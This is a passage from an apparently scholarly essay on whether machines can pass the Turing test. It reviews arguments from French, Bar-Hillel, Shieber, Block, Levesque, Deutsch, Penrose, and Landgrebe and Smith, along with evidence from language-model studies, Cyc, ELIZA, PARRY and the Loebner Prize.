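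French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tested the program on questions of their own and it did very badly. They asked 26 students to rate lawyers as various things, and the students thought lawyers most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. PMI-IR gave slimeballs its lowest rating, 1.06, slightly below kangaroos at 1.17. It also judged "John" the best of twenty names for a father and the best for a mother, and its ratings for the two parts had a correlation of 0.99. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

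French and Labiouse blamed PMI-IR's failure on its lack of experience and its ignorance of how things in the world are related. But anyone could learn from text alone that John is a man's name and that mothers are women. PMI-IR failed because it only counted how often words appeared near each other, and "mother" usually appears near "father". So although the experiment is strong evidence against that method, it is weak evidence about what text contains.

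### French's change of mind

By 2012 French had shifted his position. *Dusting off the Turing test* (French, 2012) begins with a small experiment in which readers put their palms together with the fingers spread, fold down the two middle fingers until their knuckles touch, and try to separate each of the other pairs in turn. The ring fingers will hardly part. A computer without a body could not learn this by trying it, but French remarked that somebody had almost certainly done the experiment and might well have described it on the internet, where a program could find it.

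French then imagined recordings of everything that you and perhaps millions of other people had ever said, heard, read and seen, with touch and smell added later. Researchers had already recorded about 200,000 hours in one child's home, covering 85% of the child's waking experience up to age three. He suggested that a machine with such data might build a network of associations similar enough to yours to pass the test, including questions about Flugblogs.

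This is a real retreat from French's 1990 position, because he no longer required the machine to live a human life, only to have detailed records of other people's lives. But he put the suggestion as a question, and he assumed that software would exist to analyse and connect the records. That software would have had to solve most of the problems that were still unsolved in 2012, so his later view is compatible with the need for new foundations. He still did not recommend the test as a goal. Eight months later, in *Moving beyond the Turing test* (2012), he urged researchers to build informative machines that would never pass it.

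Language models then passed the short test without the record of a person's whole sensory life that French had imagined. Their builders gave them only text and, in many cases, pictures.

### What language models know about the senses

Psychologists have a standard way of measuring some of the associations French had in mind. They ask people to rate words, for instance on how strongly they experience "flower" by smelling. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) describes the largest collection of such ratings for English, in which 3,500 people rated 39,707 words on six kinds of perception, including sensations inside the body, and on actions with five parts of the body. Researchers can give a language model the same instructions and compare its ratings with people's.

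Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, did this for about 4,442 words and four models. They added seven ratings not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine. A witness in a Turing test is one person, not an average, so their most useful comparison is between individuals. They tested whether a model agrees with a person less than another person does. The table gives the number of ratings on which they found no credible evidence of lower agreement.

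| Model | Pictures in training | Other ratings (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

On the face of it, this supports Dreyfus, French and Kapor. The two models trained without pictures fell short of human agreement on all eleven ratings of the senses and movement. GPT-4 did much better but still fell short on five, most of all on hearing. The models had still learned a good deal. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports median correlations with people's average ratings for the senses and movement of 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4.

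Training on images may explain why GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4 improved mostly in ratings closely connected with vision, and the strength of that connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in its gains. For Gemini and PaLM the figure was only 26%, and Gemini matched people on none of the eleven ratings even though it was also trained on images. The companies changed many other things between these models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also both been trained on human feedback, in which people judged the models' answers, so GPT-3.5's results don't isolate what a model can learn from text alone.

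The poor results for movement may partly reflect how the researchers had to pose the questions. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), a similar comparison, left out the ratings of body parts because the human raters' instructions included pictures of the body, which a text-only model cannot process.

Other evidence is more favourable to learning from text. Qiu (2025) reports that structured, human-like concepts can emerge from language prediction without any contact with the world, and that they fit both human judgements and patterns of brain activity. Xu and colleagues also mention studies in which people born with little or no sight represent colours much as sighted people do. These people have other senses, so they are an imperfect model of a machine, but the studies show that language can make up for a missing kind of experience.

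### What comes to mind

A rating task specifies which feature a model should consider, whereas an interrogator can ask what a word brings to mind. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on this kind of open question. Each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". The researchers used another model to sort the answers into four classes: the senses and movement, feelings and internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. Checking samples by hand made little difference to the results.

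The models produced too many verbal associations and too few feelings. Even when a model mentioned the senses about as often as people did, it tended to mention them for different words. The best model's pattern correlated with the human pattern at about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and a different set of classes, the corresponding correlations were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did not do reliably better, and the models resembled one another far more than they resembled people.

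These gaps are striking, but the human figures compare the averages of groups, and a single witness who lists four things for each word will match the average less well than a group does. The researchers also did not ask the models to pose as a person, and a builder would tell them to do so before a Turing test.

The same 21 models did much better when they only had to rate words. On 751 nouns and 14 ratings, the best model reached 0.76, against a human figure of 0.89, and larger models scored higher. So the models have much of the information but do not use it as people do when the task does not ask for it. Chlapanis and colleagues found features inside Google's Gemma models connected with the senses and social life, and strengthening these features made the models mention such things more often. This suggests that the gap in free association comes at least partly from how the models tend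 to respond, which builders can change.

### When both sides prepare

All of these experiments used real words, mostly without context, and none of them ran French's procedure as a conversation with a human rival. His procedure also picks the witness closer to the average, even though a real person can be quite far from it. He had no reason to worry about this flaw in 1990. Suppose that on a ten-point scale people typically differ from the average by 2 points on each question, while a machine's guesses at the average are typically off by 1.5. (Both figures are invented, and the calculation assumes independent errors that follow a bell curve.) Over 50 questions the machine would come closer to the average about 98% of the time, and the interrogator would declare it human. If she became suspicious of witnesses who were too typical, the machine could add random variation to its answers.

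French and Labiouse proposed a better plan for the interrogator. She tries her questions on the machine's method beforehand and keeps only those it gets wrong. If the machine is typically off by 3 points on the remaining questions and a person is still off by 2, ten questions are enough to identify the machine about 89% of the time, and twenty raise this to about 96%. Ten ratings fit easily into a five-minute test. The plan requires access to the machine, or to one very like it, before the test. It is also far from what Turing had in mind when he asked for interrogators who were not experts.

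The builders can prepare as well. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts pictures, on people's ratings of how words relate to the senses and movement. They measured how well the model agreed with people about which words are alike in these respects. On 1,572 English words, the training raised the correlation from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings alone raised it to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's agreement with people about movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

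French had argued that surveys would not help because builders could never ask about everything. In this experiment the model, without acquiring a body, extended what it learned from some ratings to other words, another language and another kind of experience. But it did so incompletely, and agreement about taste rose only from 0.36 to 0.56. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers instead of ratings, its ratings of individual words hardly improved. An interrogator might therefore defeat this kind of preparation by asking about the same experience in an unfamiliar way.

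The argument from experience has failed as a claim about what a machine needs to pass at all, at least in short tests with lay interrogators, because machines that have never lived a human life have passed them. Jones and Bergen also found that questions about human experience were among the least effective. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) gives "what does warmth feel like?" as an example. The machines that passed did depend on other people's experience, which reached them through text, human feedback and sometimes pictures, but Kapor thought this kind of dependence would be inadequate.

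The argument still holds in a weaker form when the interrogator has prepared. The models of early 2026 still differed from people in ways that an interrogator could measure in advance and exploit. The evidence does not support French's original claim that only living a human life could remove such differences, because training on surveys removed a large part of one of them. Such training will probably work best on the kinds of question that builders have thought of. French's finger experiment became much less useful as a question after he published it in a journal. An interrogator who wants to rely on human experience now would do better to devise questions that nobody has written about, try them on people, and keep the answers private until the test.

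## The case that a theory of language and thought is missing

Even if text carries enough traces of human experience for a machine to pass the Turing test, its builders still need a method for turning that text into sensible replies to remarks nobody has made before. Several critics thought builders would never get such a method by improving their existing programs, because nobody understood how language and thought work. Some expected research to supply the missing theory one day, while others thought no computer program could ever produce such replies.

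### The box in the pen

The problem came up early in machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) gave the example of Little John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. English readers choose the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big boxes and both kinds of pen are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make this choice.

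Bar-Hillel was arguing partly against Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research on machine translation. Weaver expected that enough of the surrounding words would settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers but not for computers. The story contains nothing about size, so a machine could examine every word of it without finding the fact it needs.

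When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they first suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which he thought too fanciful to discuss, and that even this would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

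He also explained why partial success had misled so many researchers. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible combinations of English words. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 81 combinations remain. The program has eliminated more than 99% of the combinations and seems nearly finished, but the four remaining words are the hard ones. Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy", a term he took from other researchers. He expected the last 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent to stay out of reach.

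In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus credits Bar-Hillel with a more general name for the mistake, the *first step fallacy*, which is treating a limited early success as a reason to expect success in the end. For example, every step up a hill takes a walker higher, but that is no reason to expect more walking to take them to the sky.

The warning is sound, but it shows only that early success is weak evidence, not where progress will stop. Bar-Hillel (1962) and a growing minority believed that machine translation had reached an impasse and would probably need "a radical change in the whole approach". This was a good judgement about the dictionaries and grammatical rules of the time, since nobody matched skilled human translators by adding more of them. But his claim about every imaginable program was wrong, because language models routinely choose between meanings of this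 kind, and nobody had to write them an encyclopedia of sizes. Weaver's hope for context was better founded than Bar-Hillel allowed, although machines turned out to need a vast amount of other text as well as the page they are translating.

### A flight prize in 1492

The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber applied similar reasoning to the Turing test in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). He had refereed the first Loebner competition in 1991. Its founder had reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test. Shieber thought the prize was premature and compared it with two prizes for human-powered flight, one real and one imaginary.

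In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. A team won the prize in 1977. Building the aircraft was very difficult, but it required no basic discovery, because people already understood the aerodynamics, the materials and the human body well enough.

Shieber then imagined a prize founded in 1492 for the highest human-powered flight of the year. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the airfoil (the wing shape that produces lift), so everyone else builds bigger springs for the next contest. Over the next twenty-five years, Leonardo da Vinci and others make a good deal of progress by studying anatomy and the flight of birds, but none of it shows up in the height of the jumps, and the head of the prize committee announces that there has been little progress.

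Shieber thought AI was in that position in 1994, with programs relying on tricks such as handing the interrogator's own words back to her as a question. He doubted that an easier contest would help, since any test within reach of the programs of the time would also reward tricks. In a series of message-understanding contests sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, entrants had been moving away from sophisticated language processing towards methods like spotting keywords. He wanted the prize money to reward basic research on intelligent behaviour instead.

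The comparison shows how contest scores can fail to reflect advances in a science, or rise without bringing the goal any closer. It cannot show whether a field still lacks the science it needs, as human-powered flight did in 1492, or has it, as flight did in 1959. An expert in 1959 could check that all the sciences human-powered flight depended on were in place. There was no agreed list of what conversation depended on, so Shieber had to judge for himself how much was missing.

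Part of Shieber's judgement has held up well, since nobody won by refining the programs of 1991. His suggestion that the way forward lay in understanding intelligent behaviour has held up less well. The builders of language models usually can't explain in detail how a model arrives at a particular reply. If they found the airfoil, they found it without a theory of flight, just as people built gliders that worked before physicists had a good theory of lift.

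### Why a machine cannot store every conversation

A machine that stored a reply for every possible conversation would need no theory of language or thought, but it would be too large to build. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his example, a large team writes down every possible one-hour typed conversation in which the machine's replies make sense. They might base the replies on what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line from it.

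Block thought this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", and he used it to argue that sensible conversation does not prove intelligence. For this argument, the machine only had to be logically possible, but anyone who wanted to enter it in a Turing test would have to build it. Block considered a rough estimate that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test needs about 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations.

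Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, counted more cautiously. Counting every string of letters would include a great deal of gibberish. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit of information, which means that an extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts and does not multiply it by the size of the alphabet. On this measure, conversations of 1,000 characters number about

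2^1000 ≈ 10^301

A person who types 40 words a minute produces 1,000 characters in five minutes, so this is about the size of a short test.

Block noticed that the machine could save space by storing its conversations as a tree with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so that only the interrogator's words add branches. If she types half of the 1,000 characters, the tree needs about 2^500 (3 × 10^150) branches.

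Shieber estimated the most a machine could store by assuming that every cube of space 10^-35 metres wide can hold one bit, which gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre. He put the volume of the accessible universe at no more than 10^79 cubic metres, which makes 10^184 bits, and rounded this up to 10^200 for safety. The tree for a conversation of about 670 characters would use all of it. A stricter limit from the physics of gravity allows only about 10^120 bits, which the tree for 400 characters would use up. The tree for a five-minute test fits under the generous limit but is more than 10^30 times too large for the strict one. The conclusion is not sensitive to the physics, because each extra character doubles the storage required. Even if Shieber's generous estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, a conversation of about 4,000 characters would be enough to exhaust the storage.

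A memory as large as the universe would also be useless in conversation, because most of its replies would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, therefore required the memory to be close enough for replies to arrive in time. Such a machine could cover at most about 27 seconds of conversation at the speed of ordinary speech, or 18 under the stricter limit. A memory one mile in radius that holds a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre would cover less than six seconds.

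Block's partial answer was that a machine only has to do as well as people, who misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject. He suggested a hybrid with a fairly small number of stored conversations and tricks for everything else. Against real interrogators this could work better than one would expect from the number of possible conversations, since many interrogators begin with the same few questions. But any store that fits in the universe covers a vanishingly small share of the possible conversations, so the hybrid depends on its tricks as soon as the interrogator says something unusual. Luck would not hide this weakness over many conversations. Shieber calculated that a machine able to handle fewer than half of all conversations has only about a 1 in 500 chance of handling more than three-quarters of 100 chosen at random.

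The count therefore proves that a machine which reliably passes must generalise, meaning that it must reply suitably to conversations that nobody stored in it. But generalising may not require a new theory. There are about 10^200 pairs of 100-digit numbers, far too many to store the sum of each, yet a short program can add any pair by the method that children learn at school. The count does not settle whether a workable method for conversation is already available too.

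### Winograd schemas

The Toronto computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that a machine could pass only by generalising correctly from an understanding of the situation. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed it as a replacement for the Turing test, where they thought a program could evade questions by joking and changing the subject. In one example, a trophy will not go into a brown suitcase "because it's too big", and the machine has to say what "it" refers to. Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, who had used a pair of sentences of this kind in 1972.

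The answer is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. The examiners pick one version at random, so a program that relies on a superficial clue such as word order, which is the same in both versions, is right only half the time. Levesque and colleagues also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve from word associations. When a question asked whether a racecar or the school bus it passed was going fast, they changed the racecar to a delivery truck, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

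They called the test "Google-proof" and thought that a large collection of English text would probably not help much. In their view, a machine would have to work out what was going on to do better than guessing. This clear prediction put Bar-Hillel's argument in a form that people could score.

The only contest took place in 2016. Good schemas are slow to write (Ernest Davis managed about three an hour), so the first round used 60 ambiguous pronouns from books and other published text. The organisers had first tested a larger set of questions on people. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 91% of the answers from 21 participants agreed with the intended ones, and that the organisers kept questions on which people agreed very reliably.

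Six programs entered. The organisers' page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, lists the best score as 58%, or 35 right answers out of 60, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China. Even this score seems to have required a repair, since a news report in the AI Incident Database says that Liu's team claimed almost 60% after fixing how its program parsed the questions. Someone guessing between two answers on each question would get at least 35 right about 12% of the time. The organisers awarded no prize and did not hold the second round, which was to use true schemas.

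Three years later, programs had nearly passed the test. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original collection scored 57.1% in 2018. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on 273 of the sentences in May 2019, and that another group reached 90.1% that November, close to the human level. Both groups used language models trained first on large amounts of ordinary text and then on problems resembling the schemas.

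People disagreed about what this showed, and the disagreement began before the result. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, had told Leora Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he got his result.

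Critics complained that some schemas were easier than intended. In one, a tree falls through the roof and the owner of the house has to get "it" repaired. A program can choose the roof because people often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees. Critics found 37 such sentences among the 273. A program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would average about 57%, very close to the score of the first system to beat chance. To reach 90.1%, though, it would also have to solve about 89% of the other 236, so these simple associations cannot explain the later result.

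Elazar and others made a broader criticism, blaming lenient scoring, remaining flaws in the sentences, and answers or reasoning that had leaked in from the training text. When they corrected for these, the models' performance dropped significantly. However, Kocijan and colleagues point out that Elazar's group studied models trained on labelled examples of the task, so their analysis does not cover the later successes of models trained without such examples.

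Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the challenge, joined Kocijan in accepting that it had been beaten. They concluded that solving schemas is not a good test of common sense, and that they had been wrong to assume a machine must solve a problem the way people do. They did not think the language models of 2022 could reason consistently well about everyday situations.

The dispute matters less than it seems for the question of what passing requires, because both explanations contradict the prediction that a large collection of text would not help much. Either the models acquired some common sense from text, or the schemas never required it. The suspicion remains that machines do well on many small questions of one type and badly elsewhere. After the schemas were defeated, Kocijan and colleagues, who included Levesque's co-authors, suggested checking this by asking open questions with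 free answers or by probing a system interactively. That is rather like judging a conversation, which Levesque had proposed the schemas to avoid.

### Deutsch, Penrose, and Landgrebe and Smith

In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, the physicist David Deutsch argued that the laws of physics guarantee that a computer could think, because a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain, as closely as one likes. But he thought nobody would write a program that thinks until philosophers had explained how people create new explanations. He compared hoping to succeed without that understanding to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough.

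Deutsch followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by making guesses and then criticising them, not by generalising from repeated observations. Deutsch gave the example that at the end of 1999, every year he had lived through had begun with the digits 19, but he expected the next to begin with 20 because he understood how the numbering worked. A machine that learned from data would have got this wrong if such learning only meant expecting more of the same.

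But learning from data can mean more than that. Text contains many examples of counting, and a program that learns the pattern will expect 2000 after 1999. Deutsch could fairly reply that such a program borrows an explanation people have already created. The imitation game allows borrowing, though, and in a short conversation the human witness also relies mostly on other people's explanations.

Deutsch's claim was about thinking, which he did not believe behaviour alone could define. It applies to the Turing test only if passing requires the ability to create explanations. Read that way, the claim is false for the five-minute test, which machines have passed without any agreed philosophical theory of how explanations arise. In a long expert test, the interrogator could make up a problem that nobody has discussed and ask both witnesses to explain it. If a machine built without such a theory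 kept giving explanations as good as the human's, that would be strong evidence against his claim.

Roger Penrose thought the missing piece was in physics. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he started from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their understanding cannot come from following such rules, and the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. Critics reply that a mathematician can see that such a statement is true only if she already knows the rules are consistent, and nobody has shown that people know this about the rules that might describe their own reasoning. Turing had answered a simpler version of the argument in 1950 by pointing out that people often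 give wrong answers too. Even if Penrose is right, an interrogator would have to know the machine's exact rules to construct a statement it cannot prove. But Penrose expected a sufficiently thorough conversation to reveal a computer's lack of understanding, so repeated success by ordinary computers in long expert tests would be strong evidence against him.

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith made the most direct claim about the test, arguing in *There Is No General AI* (2019) that no computer can pass it, for mathematical reasons. They developed the argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). In their view, a computer can only carry out a mathematical model, which people either write themselves or fit to examples. They argued that people cannot write a model of dialogue, because what a remark means depends on the setting, the speakers' intentions and everything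 they have said so far, and speakers keep changing direction. Fitting a model to examples would not help, they argued, because a fitted model is reliable only for cases that resemble its examples, and human dialogue constantly produces cases that do not. They added that nobody knows how to give a machine a personality and intentions like a person's, but they accepted that machines could manage conversations in very restricted settings.

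Landgrebe and Smith's description of dialogue is mostly right, but the machine's task is easier than modelling dialogue completely. It only has to find one reply that a person might plausibly give, and there are usually many. A model can also learn something from old conversations that applies to new ones, even if they don't resemble each other on the surface. Interrogators could raise any subject in the short tests that language models have passed, so those tests were not restricted in the way Landgrebe and Smith had in mind.

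Their defenders can reasonably reply that five minutes is too short for the difficulty to appear, because small risks add up. Suppose that each reply has a 1% chance of revealing the machine. It will go undetected for 20 replies about 82% of the time, but for 300 replies only about 5% of the time. If its builders reduce the risk to 0.1%, it will go undetected for 300 replies about 74% of the time. So a machine that passes short tests and fails long ones may just need further improvement. To establish impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith have to show that the risk cannot fall far enough. Their case would look much stronger if the rate of such mistakes levelled off well above the human rate, whatever builders tried. A machine that reliably passed long tests by experts would refute it.

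## Two engineering programmes before language models: hand-coded knowledge and chatbot contests

Long before language models, two groups tried to extend existing methods until programs could hold a conversation. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in Texas in 1984, set out to write down common sense by hand. Chatbot builders, starting with ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote rules for producing plausible replies. If more work on these methods had been enough, the programs should have come closer to human conversation as their builders added entries and rules.

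### What an entry in Cyc did

Lenat shared Bar-Hillel's view of the problem but thought people could solve it. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) used the box and pen example to argue that choosing the right meaning becomes trivial once a machine has a few facts about boxes and pens. He hired people to write a knowledge base even larger than the universal encyclopedia Bar-Hillel had dismissed, because it had to include what encyclopedias leave out. His examples include the facts that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter while half a table is not a table.

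At first, an entry was a form with labelled blanks. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) shows one for smelting, which lists metal ore and coke as the inputs and a blast furnace as the place. The team took such facts from encyclopedia articles and then added what the writer had assumed readers would know. For example, a reader who learns that Napoleon died and that Wellington was sad must infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. The forms proved awkward for more complicated statements, such as what one country believes another wants, so the team moved to formal logic around 1990.

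Lenat gave an example of the later kind of entry in his chapter of *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009). In plain English, the entries are:

- Every robbery is a violent crime.
- The victim of a violent crime feels fear while it is happening.
- Robbery8092 is a robbery. John committed it, and Nancy was the victim.

Cyc stores Nancy's part as `(victim Robbery8092 Nancy)`. When someone asks what Nancy felt, the program searches for rules that infer feelings and finds the rule that victims of violent crime feel fear. It then checks that Robbery8092 was a violent crime, which follows from the first entry, and that Nancy was the victim, which is already stored. Cyc therefore answers that she felt fear. If someone asks whether Nancy felt sleepy, Cyc can only report that the answer is unknown until a person adds a rule that frightened people are rarely sleepy.

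General rules save a lot of work, since the one about violent crime also covers stabbings nobody has described to the program. But somebody still has to think of each rule, and often nobody notices that one is missing until a question depends on it. Most rules have exceptions. People cannot normally see each other's hearts, but a surgeon can during an operation. The team therefore treated most entries as true by default and sorted them into contexts, so that vampires could exist in fiction but not in the real world. General logical reasoning over these entries was very slow, and by the time of Lenat's chapter the team had written more than 720 special-purpose reasoning modules. They later found that Cyc ran faster with its most general reasoning module switched off.

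### Lenat's estimates and what happened

Lenat's chapter contains one of the clearest statements of the engineering view. He thought that conversation depends mostly on having enough knowledge, and that getting a computer to combine its knowledge by deduction was a big engineering task that needed no scientific breakthrough. He argued that hardware was not the obstacle, because nobody could show a program that had human-level intelligence but ran a thousand times too slowly.

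Lenat added that a machine in a Turing test would have to make human mistakes. If it pretends to get 4,804 × 5,931 wrong, it has to give a wrong answer that a person might give, which rules out 42. It should also rate "Mr. F has had a heart attack and is over 55" as more likely than "Mr. F has had a heart attack", as most people do, although the first can't be more likely than the second. Lenat considered imitating such mistakes a waste of effort and aimed to build a useful assistant instead. Cyc is therefore indirect evidence about the Turing test, but Lenat did expect it to converse and to learn by reading.

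In 1983, Lenat, Alan Kay and Marvin Minsky estimated that writing down common sense would take about 1,000 person-years. The plan published in 1985 gave a smaller figure for encoding a one-volume encyclopedia. The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, and each worker would encode a paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year, that comes to 150 person-years, though the forecasts kept changing afterwards.

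| Year | Work so far | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The first encyclopedia articles | Most of a desk encyclopedia within about ten years |
| 1995 | About 1 million entries, 100 person-years | High hopes for reading and learning within ten years |
| 2001 | About 1.5 million entries | 100 million entries by 2007 |
| 2006 | More than 750 person-years | Learning on its own might be the main source of growth within five to ten years |
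| 2022 | About 30 million entries, 2,000 person-years, $200 million | |

The counts of entries are only a rough guide. Whitten (1996), in *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0*, counted about 400,000 "significant assertions" at around the time Lenat was reporting a million. Lenat said, reasonably, that the exact number did not matter, since one general rule can replace many specific ones. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations, and a single rule saying that people in one occupation are not usually in another replaces about 500,000 rules about particular pairs. But the amount he thought necessary kept growing. In WIRED's *CYC-O*, an interview from before 1997, the interviewer noted that his estimate had risen from one million rules to two million and then four million, and Lenat said that another 20 to 40 million things still had to go in.

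A better measure is whether the early entries made later ones easier to add, as the project intended. Lenat often compared the plan to priming a pump. People would enter the first million facts by hand, and Cyc would then have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading text. In 1985, each new encyclopedia article required dozens of new common-sense entries, and Lenat and colleagues guessed that this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles.

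Adding entries to Cyc became cheaper. The project had cost about $60 million by 2002, or roughly $40 for each of its 1.5 million entries. The next $140 million paid for about 28.5 million more, at roughly $5 each. That is an eightfold fall in twenty years, although some of the later entries were probably easier because customers had already written down their own business rules. One would expect a much larger fall if Cyc had begun to learn by reading. Whitten wrote that people could ask Cyc questions but could not converse with it, and that nobody expected it to pass the Turing test soon. Hiltzik (2001) reported that the team planned to let the public see its work that summer, after 17 years. Lenat hoped that volunteers would then add millions of entries, but they did not, and the company withdrew the public version in 2017.

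Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule from which it inferred that they knew each other. This is the kind of inference Lenat wanted, but it falls far short of conversation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus views the project more kindly, and in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* calls Lenat the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work.

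Lenat predicted that Cyc would start learning long before it reached the 100 million entries he had forecast. It never reached that number, but it did pass several of the points where learning was supposed to start, so being unfinished is not enough to explain why it hadn't learned as predicted.

### ELIZA and PARRY

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA in 1966. ELIZA matches keywords to templates, and its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. If somebody types "I am afraid my boss hates me", the program scans the sentence for keywords from a ranked list and picks the highest-ranked one, say "I am". The rule for "I am" keeps the words that follow it, "afraid my boss hates me". The program then swaps the pronouns to get "afraid your boss hates you" and inserts this into a template to produce the reply "How long have you been afraid your boss hates you?"

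If the person answers "Since Tuesday", ELIZA has no keyword to match. It can then fall back on a remark like "Please go on", or reuse something it saved earlier and ask whether this has anything to do with the boss. Each rule has several replies, which the program uses in turn so that it does not repeat itself too soon. A less helpful person can easily break the illusion. If she types "I am asking you what two plus two makes", the same rule produces "How long have you been asking me what two plus two makes?"

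Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can reasonably act as if she knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient says he went for a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", he assumes she has a reason for asking. Because the patient supplies the meaning, the program needs only a few dozen keywords.

PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built at Stanford in the early 1970s, simulated a man with paranoia. Unlike ELIZA, it kept numerical levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which changed with what the interviewer typed and affected its replies. It also had a backstory about bookmakers and the Mafia. When psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, they identified the program correctly only about half the time. But they could not ask follow-up questions, and the role made the program's mistakes harder to notice, because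 a paranoid patient might also change the subject or suddenly become hostile.

### The Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize, which Shieber criticised for rewarding tricks, ran from 1991 to 2019. Interrogators exchanged typed messages with hidden programs and people, and each year's most human-like program won a few thousand dollars at most. Nobody won the larger prizes for passing the test. The rules changed often, but a selection of years gives an idea of the results.

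| Year | Conditions | Best result for a program |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | One topic for each witness | PC Therapist fooled 5 of 10 interrogators |
| 2000 | Any topic | No program fooled anyone |
| 2008 | Any topic, five minutes, program and human side by side | Elbot fooled 3 of 12 |
| 2010 | Any topic, 25 minutes, program and human side by side | Suzette fooled 1 of 4 |
| 2019 | Public vote, no human witnesses | Not comparable |

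The scores did not rise over time, but there were too few interrogators and the rules varied too much to establish a steady decline. The high score in 1991 reflects the conditions more than the program. PC Therapist's topic was "whimsical conversation", so nonsense counted as staying on the subject. Three of the ten interrogators also thought a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare was a machine.

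ALICE, which won the Loebner Prize contest in 2000, had tens of thousands of patterns with matching replies. Mitsuku, which won five times between 2013 and 2019, had hundreds of thousands of the same kind of rule. Both were much better to talk to than ELIZA, but adding ten times as many rules did not bring a program close to passing the Turing test. Robert Epstein, who helped to set up the contest, wrote in the introduction to *Parsing the Turing Test* that by some measures chatbots had made "relatively little progress since ELIZA". In his foreword to the same book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a former chair of the prize committee, called the contest a "dumbed down" version of the Turing test.

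### Cleverbot and Eugene Goostman

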